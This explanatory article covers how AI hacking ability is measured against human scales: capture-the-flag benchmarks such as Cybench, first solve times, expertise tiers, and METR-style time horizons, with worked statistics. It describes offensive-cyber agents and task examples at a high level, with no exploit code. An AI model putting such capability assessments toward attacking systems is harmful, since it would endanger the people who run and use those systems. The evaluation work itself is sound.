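# Measuring AI hacking ability against human solve times and skill levels

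## What does it mean to put AI hacking ability on a human scale?

AI systems built on large language models can search software for security flaws and write code that exploits them. This ability can help both defenders who repair flaws and attackers who exploit them, so governments and AI developers try to measure it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the most advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Evaluators like AISI give a system a set of security tasks and count how many it completes. They often describe the result in human terms, for example by saying that the system completes tasks that require several years of professional experience or that would take an expert an hour.

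### Capture-the-flag tasks and how an AI agent attempts them

Many of the tasks come from hacking competitions or imitate them. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained security puzzle. Its makers build a program, website or encrypted file with a deliberate weakness and hide a string of text, the flag, behind it. Players who find and exploit the weakness can read the flag and submit it to prove they solved the task. Hackers have held such contests since the 1990s. In the most common format, teams work through independent challenges and earn points for each one they solve.

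*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for AI systems, made up of 40 challenges from four competitions. The challenges fall into six categories: cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form), forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous. In one challenge, a website asks for a password and a one-time code. The password is in files given to the contestant, and the check on the code contains a bug. The contestant has to notice both to get the flag.

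Every Cybench task has a written description of the goal, some starter files and an evaluator, a small program that compares the submitted answer with the flag. The score is one or zero, so no judge has to assess the quality of an answer. But a CTF usually tests one skill, while a real intrusion may chain together several weaknesses that the attacker discovers along the way. To better approximate real intrusions, evaluators also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps.

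A language model on its own only produces text. To attempt a CTF, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the output. The model and scaffold together make an agent. Zhang and colleagues' agent works on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The model reads a record of its recent steps and writes a command, then the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit.

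Evaluators can set that limit in turns of the loop, time, money or tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A token budget caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt at a task. The limits vary widely. Zhang and colleagues gave each model 15 turns per task when it worked without hints. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study with Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous cyber capabilities, AISI allowed 50 million tokens and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. An AISI run under the token limit cost only around $10 on average, but running dozens of tasks several times each costs much more.

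An agent's score depends partly on its token budget. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway to a solution gets the same zero as one that made no progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes capability as a curve that rises with the budget; if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. AISI still uses a tight cap of 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time on its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks that each test a specific security skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) acknowledges that this cap understates what the models can do, but it lets AISI compare results across models.

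One run per task is rarely enough, because a model's choices are partly random, so the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. METR, a non-profit that measures how AI systems handle long software tasks, launches six independent runs per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AISI generally used ten for the Trends Report. If three of the ten attempts succeed, the task scores 0.3, and the success rate is the average score over all tasks.

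### Why a success rate needs a scale

A 60% success rate on hard tasks shows more hacking ability than the same rate on easy tasks, so the rate is difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks were. Difficulty can vary widely even within one test suite. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares freely downloadable models with closed ones on 70 tasks. AISI considered 18 of these within reach of a technically trained person with little security experience, while 25 were for people early in a security career, 19 for established professionals and 8 for veterans.

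Suppose a hypothetical system, Alpha, solves every task in the two easier groups and nothing else. It scores 43 out of 70, or 61%. A second hypothetical system, Beta, scores 60% by solving 60% of the tasks in each group, including the veterans' tasks. Their scores are almost the same, but someone responsible for defending a bank would worry far more about Beta. If the evaluator dropped the 18 easiest tasks, Alpha's score would fall to 48% and Beta's would stay at 60%, even though neither system had changed.

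A human scale gives each task a difficulty, so that readers can see what kind of task the system solved, and it expresses the result in a unit that people outside the field already know. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring AI ability in human time because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Peters, who applied their method to offensive security tasks in 2025, argues that such measures are meant to make results easy to understand, rather than to give a definitive verdict on risk. A policymaker who hears that a model can complete half of the hacking tasks that take a person a certain time understands roughly what that means, and can ask what would follow if that time grew to a day.

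Human time also makes progress easier to plot. Once the best systems solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their percentage scores are all close to 100 and no longer separate them. Hours have no upper limit, although evaluators still have to find tasks long enough to challenge the best systems. AISI calls expert time an inexact predictor of performance, but uses it as a measure of autonomy because it can draw trends from it.

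### Three scales in outline

The first solve time, which players call first blood, is the time between a challenge opening in a competition and any team first submitting a correct answer. Collecting it takes an evaluator almost no work, since the competition has already produced it. Zhang and colleagues preferred it to the points that organisers assign, because organisers set those by judgement before anyone has tried the challenge. First solve times in Cybench run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. An evaluator can use these times to report the longest first solve time among the tasks that an agent solved.

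An expertise tier is the level of human skill a task demands, regardless of how long the task takes. AISI uses four tiers. A "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, has some technical background but little or no knowledge of security. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten years or a specialism within the field. An "expert" has at least ten years of experience and deep knowledge of several areas. A system's result is either its success rate in each tier or the highest tier in which it has completed a task.

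A time horizon describes an AI system, whereas a first solve time or a tier describes a task. To calculate one, evaluators need a human time for every task in the suite. They can time people doing the task (a human baseline) or ask an expert how long it would take (an expert estimate). They then fit a curve to find the task length at which the system succeeds with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite.

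The two hours are how long the task takes a human. METR uses this figure to measure the task's difficulty, not how long an AI runs or can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and revision. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

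### One task, three descriptions

Suppose a competition includes a small web application with a subtle flaw in its login check. The first team to solve it submits the flag 20 minutes after the challenge opens. A specialist at an evaluation institute later reads the solution and rates the task "practitioner". The institute also hires security experts to attempt the task alone, with the same instructions an AI agent would get. They typically need four hours.

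All three descriptions can be correct. Twenty minutes is the time of the fastest team out of perhaps several hundred. Its members could divide the work, and one of them may have seen the trick before. Four hours is the time for one competent person who is new to the puzzle. "Practitioner" describes the background the task requires, and would still apply if a practitioner needed a whole day.

Suppose an AI agent solves this task in five runs out of ten and does equally well on other tasks of the same kind. Measured by tier, it completes half of the practitioner tasks. Its 50% time horizon is about four hours based on the experts' times, but about 20 minutes based on first solve times. The two horizons differ by a factor of twelve for the same performance. Because both are expressed in units of time, a reader can't tell what either one means without knowing which human times the evaluator used.

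### Human difficulty and AI ability

Evaluators often use one scale to measure both how hard a task is for people and how able an AI system is, but these are separate things. Human difficulty depends on the task and the people who attempt it, so evaluators could measure it even if no AI existed. AI difficulty is how hard the same task is for AI systems, which evaluators can see in their success rates. A system's ability is broader than its performance on any one task, because it includes how well the system would do on tasks it has not yet attempted.

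Evaluators move from rating a task's difficulty to rating an AI system's skill with almost no comment. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, which announces a scoring system for the difficulty of finding and exploiting software flaws, explains that Irregular takes task difficulty into account in order to quantify the skill level an AI has demonstrated. In rough outline, specialists first rate a set of tasks by the human skill they demand. If an AI system then solves most of the practitioner tasks and few of the expert ones, the evaluator concludes that it has practitioner-level skill and expects it to do about as well on other tasks with the same rating.

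That conclusion assumes that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI. If this holds, an AI system's success rate would fall as the human time or the tier rises, and the point where it falls would be a fair summary of the system's ability. If the assumption fails badly, an agent might miss ten-minute tasks and complete ten-hour ones with no clear pattern. An evaluator could still compute a number, but it would depend mostly on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

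The assumption is somewhat plausible. Longer tasks tend to have more steps, each of which can go wrong, and a flaw that the best human teams missed for a day is probably hard for anyone to see. But different things slow down people and models. An expert may spend most of a four-hour task looking up how an unfamiliar tool works, while a model trained on the manual starts with that information. The human solve time would then overstate how hard the task is for the model. AISI itself warns of mismatches in both directions.

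*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline for people who write tasks for AI agents, treats difficulty for a human expert as a reasonable starting point for judging how hard a task is. It also recommends trying the task on several current models, since a task its writer thought hard may be easy for them, or the reverse.

Even if the ordering matched perfectly, the system would not be equivalent to the person named in the label. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, because the people it timed had little of the background that employees build up on the job. A system with an eight-hour time horizon therefore cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a working day. Similarly, success on practitioner-tier tasks is evidence only about the skills those tasks test, and practitioners use a wider range of skills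 than any set of self-contained puzzles covers.

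## What does the first solve time in a hacking competition measure?

When Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University published Cybench in 2024, the public collections of CTF tasks for AI systems came from contests for school and university students. The researchers wanted harder tasks and rated their difficulty by first solve time instead of organisers' points.

A first solve time depends on how difficult the task is, how many teams entered the competition, and when they started working on the task.

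### How Cybench got its times

Zhang and colleagues chose four competitions aimed at professionals, with challenges released between 2022 and 2024. They wanted recent tasks because a model may have seen the published solution to an older one during training. They also checked how many of each competition's challenges still worked and how good the published solutions were. For every task, they wrote a script that carries out the solution, to confirm that the task could be solved. They picked tasks whose first solve times rise fairly smoothly on a logarithmic scale, from 2 minutes for a reverse engineering task called Loot Stash to 24 hours and 54 minutes for a cryptography task called Robust CBC.

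The four competitions kept different records, so the times come from different calculations.

| Competition | Tasks | Teams | How Zhang and colleagues obtained the first solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox (Cyber Apocalypse 2024) | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest timestamp among the eight teams that solved every challenge, minus the start of the competition |
| SekaiCTF (2022 and 2023) | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcement of each first solve, minus the time when organisers released that challenge |
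| GlacierCTF (2023) | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcement of each first solve, minus the start of the competition |
| HKCert | 2 | over 500 | Announcements that organisers wrote by hand, plus some inference |

The HackTheBox times cover the most tasks, but all 17 are upper limits on the true first solve times. The competition's website listed when a given team solved each challenge, but not who solved it first, so Zhang and colleagues looked up the eight teams that solved every challenge. Cybench would have missed any faster solve by one of the other 4,485 teams.

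The two HKCert times are even rougher. For one task, an announcement 32 minutes into the competition reported that ten teams had already solved it, so Cybench lists 32 minutes. For the other, MOTP, the website with a leaked password and a faulty one-time code described earlier, organisers announced the first solves 4 hours and 52 minutes after the start. They had labelled MOTP "easy" and had released a new wave of challenges at the four-hour mark without recording which ones. Zhang and colleagues inferred that MOTP was in that wave and gave it 52 minutes. If it had been available from the start, the figure would be 4 hours and 52 minutes.

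### What the models solved in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models with one attempt per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven of the 40 tasks, GPT-4o solved five, and the other six models each solved two to four. Without hints, no model solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. The next task in the ranking had a first solve time of 20 minutes, so the limit was somewhere between 11 and 20 minutes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that first solve time is a strong indicator of how difficult a task is for agents.

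In their results table, only 31 of the 88 attempts at tasks of 11 minutes or less succeeded (35%), although they wrote that most did. The 88 attempts came from eight models trying eleven tasks each. Their claim would be right for tasks rather than attempts, since eight of the eleven were solved by at least one model. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in more than half of its attempts.

Among tasks with first solve times of 11 minutes or less, the time was a poor predictor of which ones a model would solve. GPT-4o solved an 11-minute task but failed the 2-minute one, and no model solved a forensics task that the fastest human team had finished in 4 minutes. The evidence from 2024 supports using first solve time to sort tasks roughly into those within a model's reach and those beyond it, but not drawing much from a difference as small as 4 minutes versus 9.

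The longest first solve time among the tasks that models solved also depended on the test conditions. Zhang and colleagues report that when the US and UK government institutes tested a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year, with a different scaffold and up to 100 turns instead of 15, it solved a task with a first solve time of 75 minutes. In a separate set of runs, Zhang and colleagues guided the models through each task with a series of questions. When models had a single attempt, only one of these runs solved a task with a first solve time over 11 minutes. In that run, GPT-4o solved MOTP, whose first solve time of 52 minutes depends on the inference about release waves.

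Later models have come close to solving the whole benchmark, so these scores are out of date. But other researchers still use the first solve times to rank tasks.

### The fastest of many teams

A first solve time is the shortest solve time among the competitors, so it tends to be lower when more people compete. A simple model shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose teams work independently and the time a team needs for a certain task follows a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If the median is 4 hours and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, about two thirds of teams would need between 1.5 and 11 hours.

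The first solve comes later than some time *t* only if every team needs longer than *t*. Call one team's chance of finishing within that time *p*. The chance that none of *N* teams has finished by then is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The typical first solve, in the sense of the median, is the time at which this chance equals one half, so:

*p* = 1 − 2^(−1/*N*)

With 100 teams, *p* is about 0.7%. On a bell curve, the fastest 0.7% lie at least 2.46 standard deviations below the middle, so the typical first solve time is 4 hours × e^(−2.46), or about 20 minutes. With 1,000 teams, *p* is about 0.07%, the cutoff is 3.20 standard deviations below the middle, and the typical first solve time is about 10 minutes. The task is the same in both cases and would take a typical team 4 hours.

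The first solve time is also noisy, since it depends on a single team. If the same 100 teams could repeat the contest many times with no memory of the task, the first solve would come between about 11 and 32 minutes in 80% of the contests. Two Cybench tasks could therefore have first solve times that far apart by luck.

The first solve time depends as much on the spread of times as on the number of teams. Imagine a tedious task that also takes the median team 4 hours, but on which teams differ less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, because nobody can finish it quickly by having a clever idea. Among 100 teams, its typical first solve time would be about 70 minutes, more than three times as long as for the earlier task. First solve times can even rank tasks in the opposite order from their medians. A tedious task with a median of only 2 hours would have a first solve time of about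 35 minutes, so it would rank as harder than the earlier 4-hour task, which the luckiest or best-prepared team solves in 20 minutes.

Real competitions differ from this model. Team abilities are not random draws, because a few very strong teams probably take many of the first solves. Many registered teams never open a given challenge, so the number of teams attempting it is smaller than the official count. Even a team that spots the answer at once needs time to download the files and type something. The figures of 20 and 10 minutes therefore shouldn't be applied to real tasks, but a first solve time will still usually be much shorter than the time a typical competent team needs.

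This also makes it hard to compare times across competitions. Under the same assumptions, the typical first solve would fall from 12 minutes among HKCert's 500 teams to between 6 and 7 minutes among HackTheBox's 4,493. Correcting for the number of teams wouldn't be simple, because Cybench's HackTheBox times are the fastest among eight very strong teams rather than all 4,493.

Peters used Cybench's first solve times as human task lengths and as anchors for estimating the lengths of other CTF tasks. A reader pointed out that the fastest team's time is not the time a typical expert would take. Peters agreed and said this could be a significant part of why his time horizons for hacking were so much shorter than METR's for software engineering.

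### When the clock starts

A second bias can make the first solve time too long, because the clock runs from the challenge's release whether or not anyone is working on it. If every strong team leaves a task until five hours into the competition, and one of them then solves it in 20 minutes, the first solve time is 5 hours and 20 minutes.

Teams face many challenges at once, so they have to choose an order. HackTheBox appears to have released all its challenges at the start, so the eight teams in Cybench's calculation had at least 17 tasks to choose from in the first minute. SekaiCTF released challenges in waves, and teams may still have been busy with earlier ones when a new wave arrived. Competitions can reduce the delay before a team starts a task by giving extra points or prizes for a first solve, which rewards teams for opening tasks that others are neglecting. Having many teams also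 helps, since only one fast team has to start with the task.

Team members can also divide up the challenges or work together on one. A time of one hour might mean that one person worked for an hour, or that five people each worked for an hour on different parts of the same problem, for a total of five hours of human labour.

Because of these effects, a reader can't tell whether a single first solve time overstates or understates the work involved. Short times are easier to interpret than long ones. If a team submitted the flag 4 minutes after release, somebody solved the task in 4 minutes. Nobody solved Robust CBC in the first 24 hours, but the record doesn't show how many of those hours any team spent on it.

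The starting point also matters when evaluators use first solve times to judge speed. *CAI* (2025), which introduces a hacking agent of the same name, compares the agent's times on Hack The Box challenges with human first solve times. If the agent's clock starts when it opens the challenge and the human clock starts at release, the comparison favors the agent on every challenge that people did not open immediately.

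### Other measures from the same competitions

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that the company Hack The Box instead estimates difficulty by how long the median participant takes from first accessing the challenge to submitting the flag. Unlike the first solve time, this measure does not shrink just because more people join, and it excludes the time before participants open the task. But it still includes time they spend asleep after opening the files. It can also only include people who submitted the flag, so on the hardest tasks it describes a small group of strong players. The study used this measure to estimate time horizons in two open competitions whose entrants ranged from casual players to professionals, and the result changed with the share of top teams that it counted as experts.

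Without a deadline, elapsed time can greatly overstate how long people spent working on a challenge. *AIRTBench* (2025) collects challenges in which the target is an AI system. On one of them, 82% of people succeeded, but their average time was 41.6 hours. Two others had averages above 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks around the clock, and people must have spent most of that time on other things.

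The share of teams that solve a challenge can be calculated without solve times. It is based on the whole field, so one lucky team hardly affects it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) uses this measure for a contest in which 51% of human teams solved one cryptography challenge and 44% solved a logic challenge. By this measure, the logic challenge was slightly harder for people, although a larger share of AI agents solved it. However, a solve rate depends on who entered. The same challenge would have a much lower rate in a beginners' contest than in an invitational final.

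Points are the oldest measure. Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF contest assigned challenges between 25 and 500 points. Such scores allow direct comparison with human teams on the leaderboard. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), the agent CTFAgent solved 19 picoCTF challenges for 1,875 points, which put it in the top 23.6% of teams. But the total doesn't show how hard the hardest of the 19 was, and a challenge rated hardest in one contest can be only moderately hard by another's standards. Zhang and colleagues likened a task with the highest rating in a university-level dataset to a Cybench task with a first solve time of 45 minutes, far below the time for Cybench's hardest task.

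Many competitions now lower a challenge's points as more teams solve it. This corrects organisers' misjudgements of its difficulty, but the final points then depend only on how many teams solved it.

None of these measures is clearly best for every purpose. Solve rates and medians are more stable than first solve times, but outsiders can often recover first solve times from old announcements, as Zhang and colleagues did. If a competition published all three, evaluators could check them against each other.

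### From a benchmark score to "the hardest task"

Risk modellers also use first solve times to estimate how much harm an AI system could add, for example by making cyberattacks more likely to succeed. They rank Cybench tasks by first solve time and describe a system by the hardest task it can do. They use a single task because security experts can judge how much a system able to solve it would help a criminal group, but can't easily judge this from an overall score such as 55%.

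Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this in a pilot study. They described a criminal group that had a 25% chance of successfully developing and deploying malware without AI. They then showed experts five Cybench tasks, with first solve times from 7 minutes to 5 hours and 30 minutes. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI system could solve. The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve everything in Cybench.

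Some experts doubted the ranking, noting that a task can have a long first solve time because it is tedious or depends on a small piece of specialised knowledge. Their estimates reflected this doubt for the second and third tasks, which had first solve times of 42 and 123 minutes. Of the five experts with final estimates listed for both, two gave the third task a lower probability than the second, one gave the same and two gave a higher one. One of the two who gave a lower probability explained that the third task took less creativity. Experts also asked whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and in one attempt or several.

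Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine attack scenarios and had to identify the hardest task that a real model could do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 55% on 37 Cybench tasks, which is about 20 tasks solved. They counted the tasks that its developer had not run as failures, which gave 20 out of the 42 in Cybench's online repository, and assumed that these 20 had the shortest first solve times. The twentieth-shortest time was 45 minutes, so they took that task as the hardest the model could do. They then moved down to the nearest task for which they had estimates. This was a 43-minute task when language models played the part of the experts, but an 11-minute task when humans gave the estimates, because the humans had considered only five tasks.

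The conversion assumes that a model solves every task up to some first solve time and none above it. Cybench's 2024 results list every attempt, so this can be checked directly. GPT-4o solved five of the 40 tasks. By the conversion, it should have solved the five with the shortest times, the longest of which took the fastest team 6 minutes. It solved only two of those five, and its other three successes were on tasks of 7, 9 and 11 minutes. Converting the number of solved tasks into a solve time therefore gave roughly the right range but was wrong about most of the tasks.

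Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate also declines gradually as first solve time rises. It succeeded in about 99% of attempts at tasks with first solve times under 21 minutes, 50% between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% above 90 minutes. The hardest task it "can do" took the fastest human team about 20 minutes or less if that means solving it almost always, but more than an hour and a half if it means solving it at least occasionally. Murray and colleagues tried three methods of conversion and found them almost perfectly consistent, but the candidates ranged from under 21 minutes to 45 before the final rounding to an available task. They acknowledge that a model able to solve a 40-minute task may fail shorter ones, and that first solve time is a noisy measure.

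Differences of this size can change a risk estimate. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, the listed final estimates average about 28% for the 7-minute task and 36% for the 42-minute task. The baseline is 25%, so the estimated help that AI gives the attackers rises from about 3 percentage points to about 11. If a modeller has only an overall score and must decide which of two such tasks it corresponds to, that choice alone could more than triple the estimated effect.

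## How do evaluators time experts or estimate how long they would take?

Evaluators can hire experts and time them to learn how long a task takes one competent person, rather than the fastest of several hundred teams. This is expensive. For METR's 2025 study of software tasks, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and some tasks still had no usable time. Evaluators therefore mix measured times with estimates, and the main hacking studies seem to rely on estimates more than METR does.

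### How METR times a task

Most of METR's longer tasks come from its own collection, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). According to *Think Fast* (2026), HCAST has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar tasks, covering cybersecurity, software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. One cyber task is a CTF with an SQL injection flaw, where a website passes a visitor's input to its database as a command. METR expects that people with a few years of professional experience in the relevant field could solve most HCAST tasks.

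METR times contractors, whom it calls baseliners. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The software engineers had more experience than the cybersecurity and machine learning specialists. METR tries to give people tasks in their own field, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that the matching is perfect.

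Baseliners work in the same computer environment as the AI agents and read the same instructions. METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating, and it discards attempts that used a forbidden AI tool. It pays for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. A program scores the answer, as it does for an agent. If a task has a graded score instead of pass or fail, the baseliner has to reach a target score.

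METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. For times of 1 hour and 4 hours, it is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean gives less weight to very slow attempts, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts AI performance better.

METR's newer set has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that people typically made about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. In the 2025 set, only 21 of the 169 times (12%) were estimates. METR bases these estimates partly on informal test runs and on measured times for similar tasks.

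Measured times also include work that has little to do with a problem's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves how to do things like forward a network port.

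Another design fixes the time people get and measures how well they do. In RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks, everyone gets eight hours to score as high as possible. METR rates each task at eight hours and uses the average human score as the pass mark for AI. This works for tasks with a graded score, but not for CTF challenges where contestants either find the flag or don't.

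### What happens to the failures

People failed in almost half of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR leaves those attempts out when it calculates task times. This makes tasks look shorter than they are for the typical person.

Suppose four experts attempt a task. Two finish, after 2 hours and 8 hours, and two give up after 10 hours. An evaluator who takes the geometric mean of the successful times records √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, but only one of the four finished in less than 8 hours. The median over all four is halfway between 8 hours and an unknown time above 10 hours, so it is above 9 hours.

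Statisticians call the two failures censored data because the evaluator knows only that these experts would have needed more than 10 hours. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They keep these patients in the analysis because dropping them would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

To include the failures, an evaluator can assume that solve times follow a certain type of curve, such as the lognormal distribution used earlier for competition teams, and look for the version of that curve that makes the observations most likely. Each success contributes *f*(*t*), the probability density at the time when the person finished. Each failure contributes *S*(*t*), the probability of needing longer than the time when the person stopped. For the four experts, the quantity to maximise is:

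*L* = *f*(2) × *f*(8) × *S*(10)²

The best-fitting curve has a median of about 10 hours. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only four people, but it is two and a half times the recorded time.

This calculation assumes that the people who stopped would have needed about as long as others who were still working at that point. METR's pay scheme makes that doubtful. Contractors could earn more by making a quick guess or giving up early and moving on to a task that suited them better. Someone who quits after 20 minutes because the task is outside their field might never finish it. Failures are easier to interpret if everyone has to keep working until the same time limit.

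Kwa and colleagues used only successful attempts for two reasons. They had too few attempts per task to work out how the chance of success rises with time, and many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI system, such as boredom or an interruption. They accept that the resulting times are probably too short, especially for long tasks, which often fewer than half of the baseliners completed. This would make AI systems look less capable than they are.

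Kwa and colleagues also calculated a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the baseliners, although METR was paying them for up to 8 hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. Even so, a 1.5-hour rating clearly did not mean that most of these professionals completed the task in 1.5 hours.

Hacking tasks may be especially prone to this bias, because a person who doesn't find the one deliberate flaw has nothing to submit. In research described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, participants, including technical people with some security background, found the harder CTFs very difficult even with eight hours and the help of AI chatbots from August 2025. If an evaluator timed such a group and counted only successes, the times for the hardest tasks would come from a few unusually good or lucky people.

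### Familiarity and specialism

How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the system. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's software and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93.

The AI models' success rates on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. This supports timing people who are new to a system, though the comparison covered only a handful of problems and three models. Contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew them but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

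For hacking, a newcomer's time is a reasonable measure of how long an outsider needs to attack an unfamiliar system. It is a worse measure for attackers who have studied one product for months, since they could be several times faster. To measure how much an AI system would help such attackers, evaluators would need to time people with similar preparation.

Solve times also depend on the expert's specialism. An expert in web security may have little experience with memory errors in compiled programs, and would spend much of a timed attempt learning the basics. Evaluators who match experts to tasks get shorter times and fewer failures than those who assign tasks at random, whose times are closer to those of a general security professional. Either choice can make sense, but a task that takes 4 hours with matched experts may take 10 hours with randomly assigned ones.

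### How far estimates miss

Kwa and colleagues checked some estimates against measured times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. Annotators had sorted the problems into four groups by how long they estimated an engineer would need after a few hours of getting to know the code. METR had contractors attempt six of the problems.

Four of the six problems were in the group for fixes of under 15 minutes. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so three exceeded the limit. Their geometric mean was 33 minutes, whereas METR had converted the label "under 15 minutes" into an estimate of about 4 minutes. The other two were in the group for 1 to 4 hours, and both took between 2 and 3 hours.

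Part of the gap is due to familiarity, since the annotators imagined an engineer who already knew the code, while the contractors were new to it. Getting oriented might add half an hour to any problem, which would make a 5-minute fix take seven times as long but a 3-hour one only about 17% longer. Six problems are too few to show how accurate estimates are in general, but they do show that estimates can be much too low for short tasks and about right for long ones. An error like this distorts the measured rate of progress, because weaker systems are tested mainly on the short tasks and stronger systems on the long ones.

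### The times behind the cyber studies

AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite and uses expert estimates for the rest. It warns that the estimates could be too high or too low, and that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed. Only six tasks take eight hours or more (the longest takes 12), and AISI has few timings for them. The latest models solve most of the shorter tasks, so their results depend heavily on the longest tasks, whose human times are least certain.

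AISI also estimates how long its cyber ranges would take a human expert. Its estimate for one of them, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, is 14 hours. The best run by any of seven models released up to February 2026 completed 22 steps (69%), which AISI equates to about 6 hours of the expert's time (43%). Weighting steps by time measures progress more realistically if the estimates are roughly right, but an error shared by many steps, such as underestimating every late one, would carry over into the total.

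Sean Peters, a software engineer who did his 2025 study as a hobby project, had no budget for timing experts. His human times came from several sources:

| Dataset | Tasks | Range of human times | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (very short terminal tasks) | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Peters did some by hand and estimated the rest |
| NL2Bash (writing terminal commands) | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | AI-assisted estimates |
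| InterCode-CTF (beginners' CTFs) | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | AI-assisted estimates |
| NYU CTF Bench (university CTFs) | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | AI-assisted estimates |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | First solve times, with a few adjustments |

For the AI-assisted estimates, Peters set some times himself as reference points, asked the model Claude 4 Opus to estimate times for a batch of tasks, reviewed the answers and repeated the process. He relied on the model more as tasks became longer and more complex, because he lacked the expertise to judge them. He had hoped to collect submission times from old competition websites, but most of the pages were gone or inaccessible.

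*BRIDGE* (2026) includes a similar procedure for Cybench. A language model receives each challenge's category and difficulty label and estimates how many minutes an experienced security researcher would need. The instructions include reference ranges, such as 5 to 10 hours for expert challenges with complex attack chains. If those ranges are too high or too low, the estimates will probably be off in the same direction.

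AI-made estimates can also make human time seem to predict AI success better than it does. A language model may give a short time to a task because the solution is familiar from its training data, and other models may solve the task for the same reason. An evaluator could check for this by timing people on a random sample of the tasks.

In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters wrote that he planned to improve on his study by paying a security professional for estimates and comparing them with first solve times. The work led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit research group in Australia. Its study used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus offered up to $100 an hour for tasks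 matched to each person's skills, such as cryptography or reverse engineering. It asked for at least 6 to 12 hours of work, and 30 or more from people whose skills matched especially well.

On the funding platform Manifund, Peters put the cost of the expert participants at about $10,000. At $100 an hour, that pays for 100 hours, or about 20 minutes per task. At $50 an hour, it pays for about 40 minutes per task. Some of the tasks take experts several hours, so unless volunteers did a great deal of unpaid work, the ten experts can't have made several full attempts at every task the way METR's contractors typically do. This is consistent with a second-hand summary by 4o4 AI, which describes the times as estimates that the ten professionals calibrated.

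The new times for Cybench seem to span a much narrower range than the first solve times. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary from Agentlab, gives 37 minutes to 6.3 hours, compared with 2 minutes to almost 25 hours in the competition records. One would expect this if the fastest teams made easy tasks look too short and late starts made hard tasks look too long. But Lyptus may have used only some of the Cybench tasks, which would account for part of the difference.

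### Small samples and unrepresentative experts
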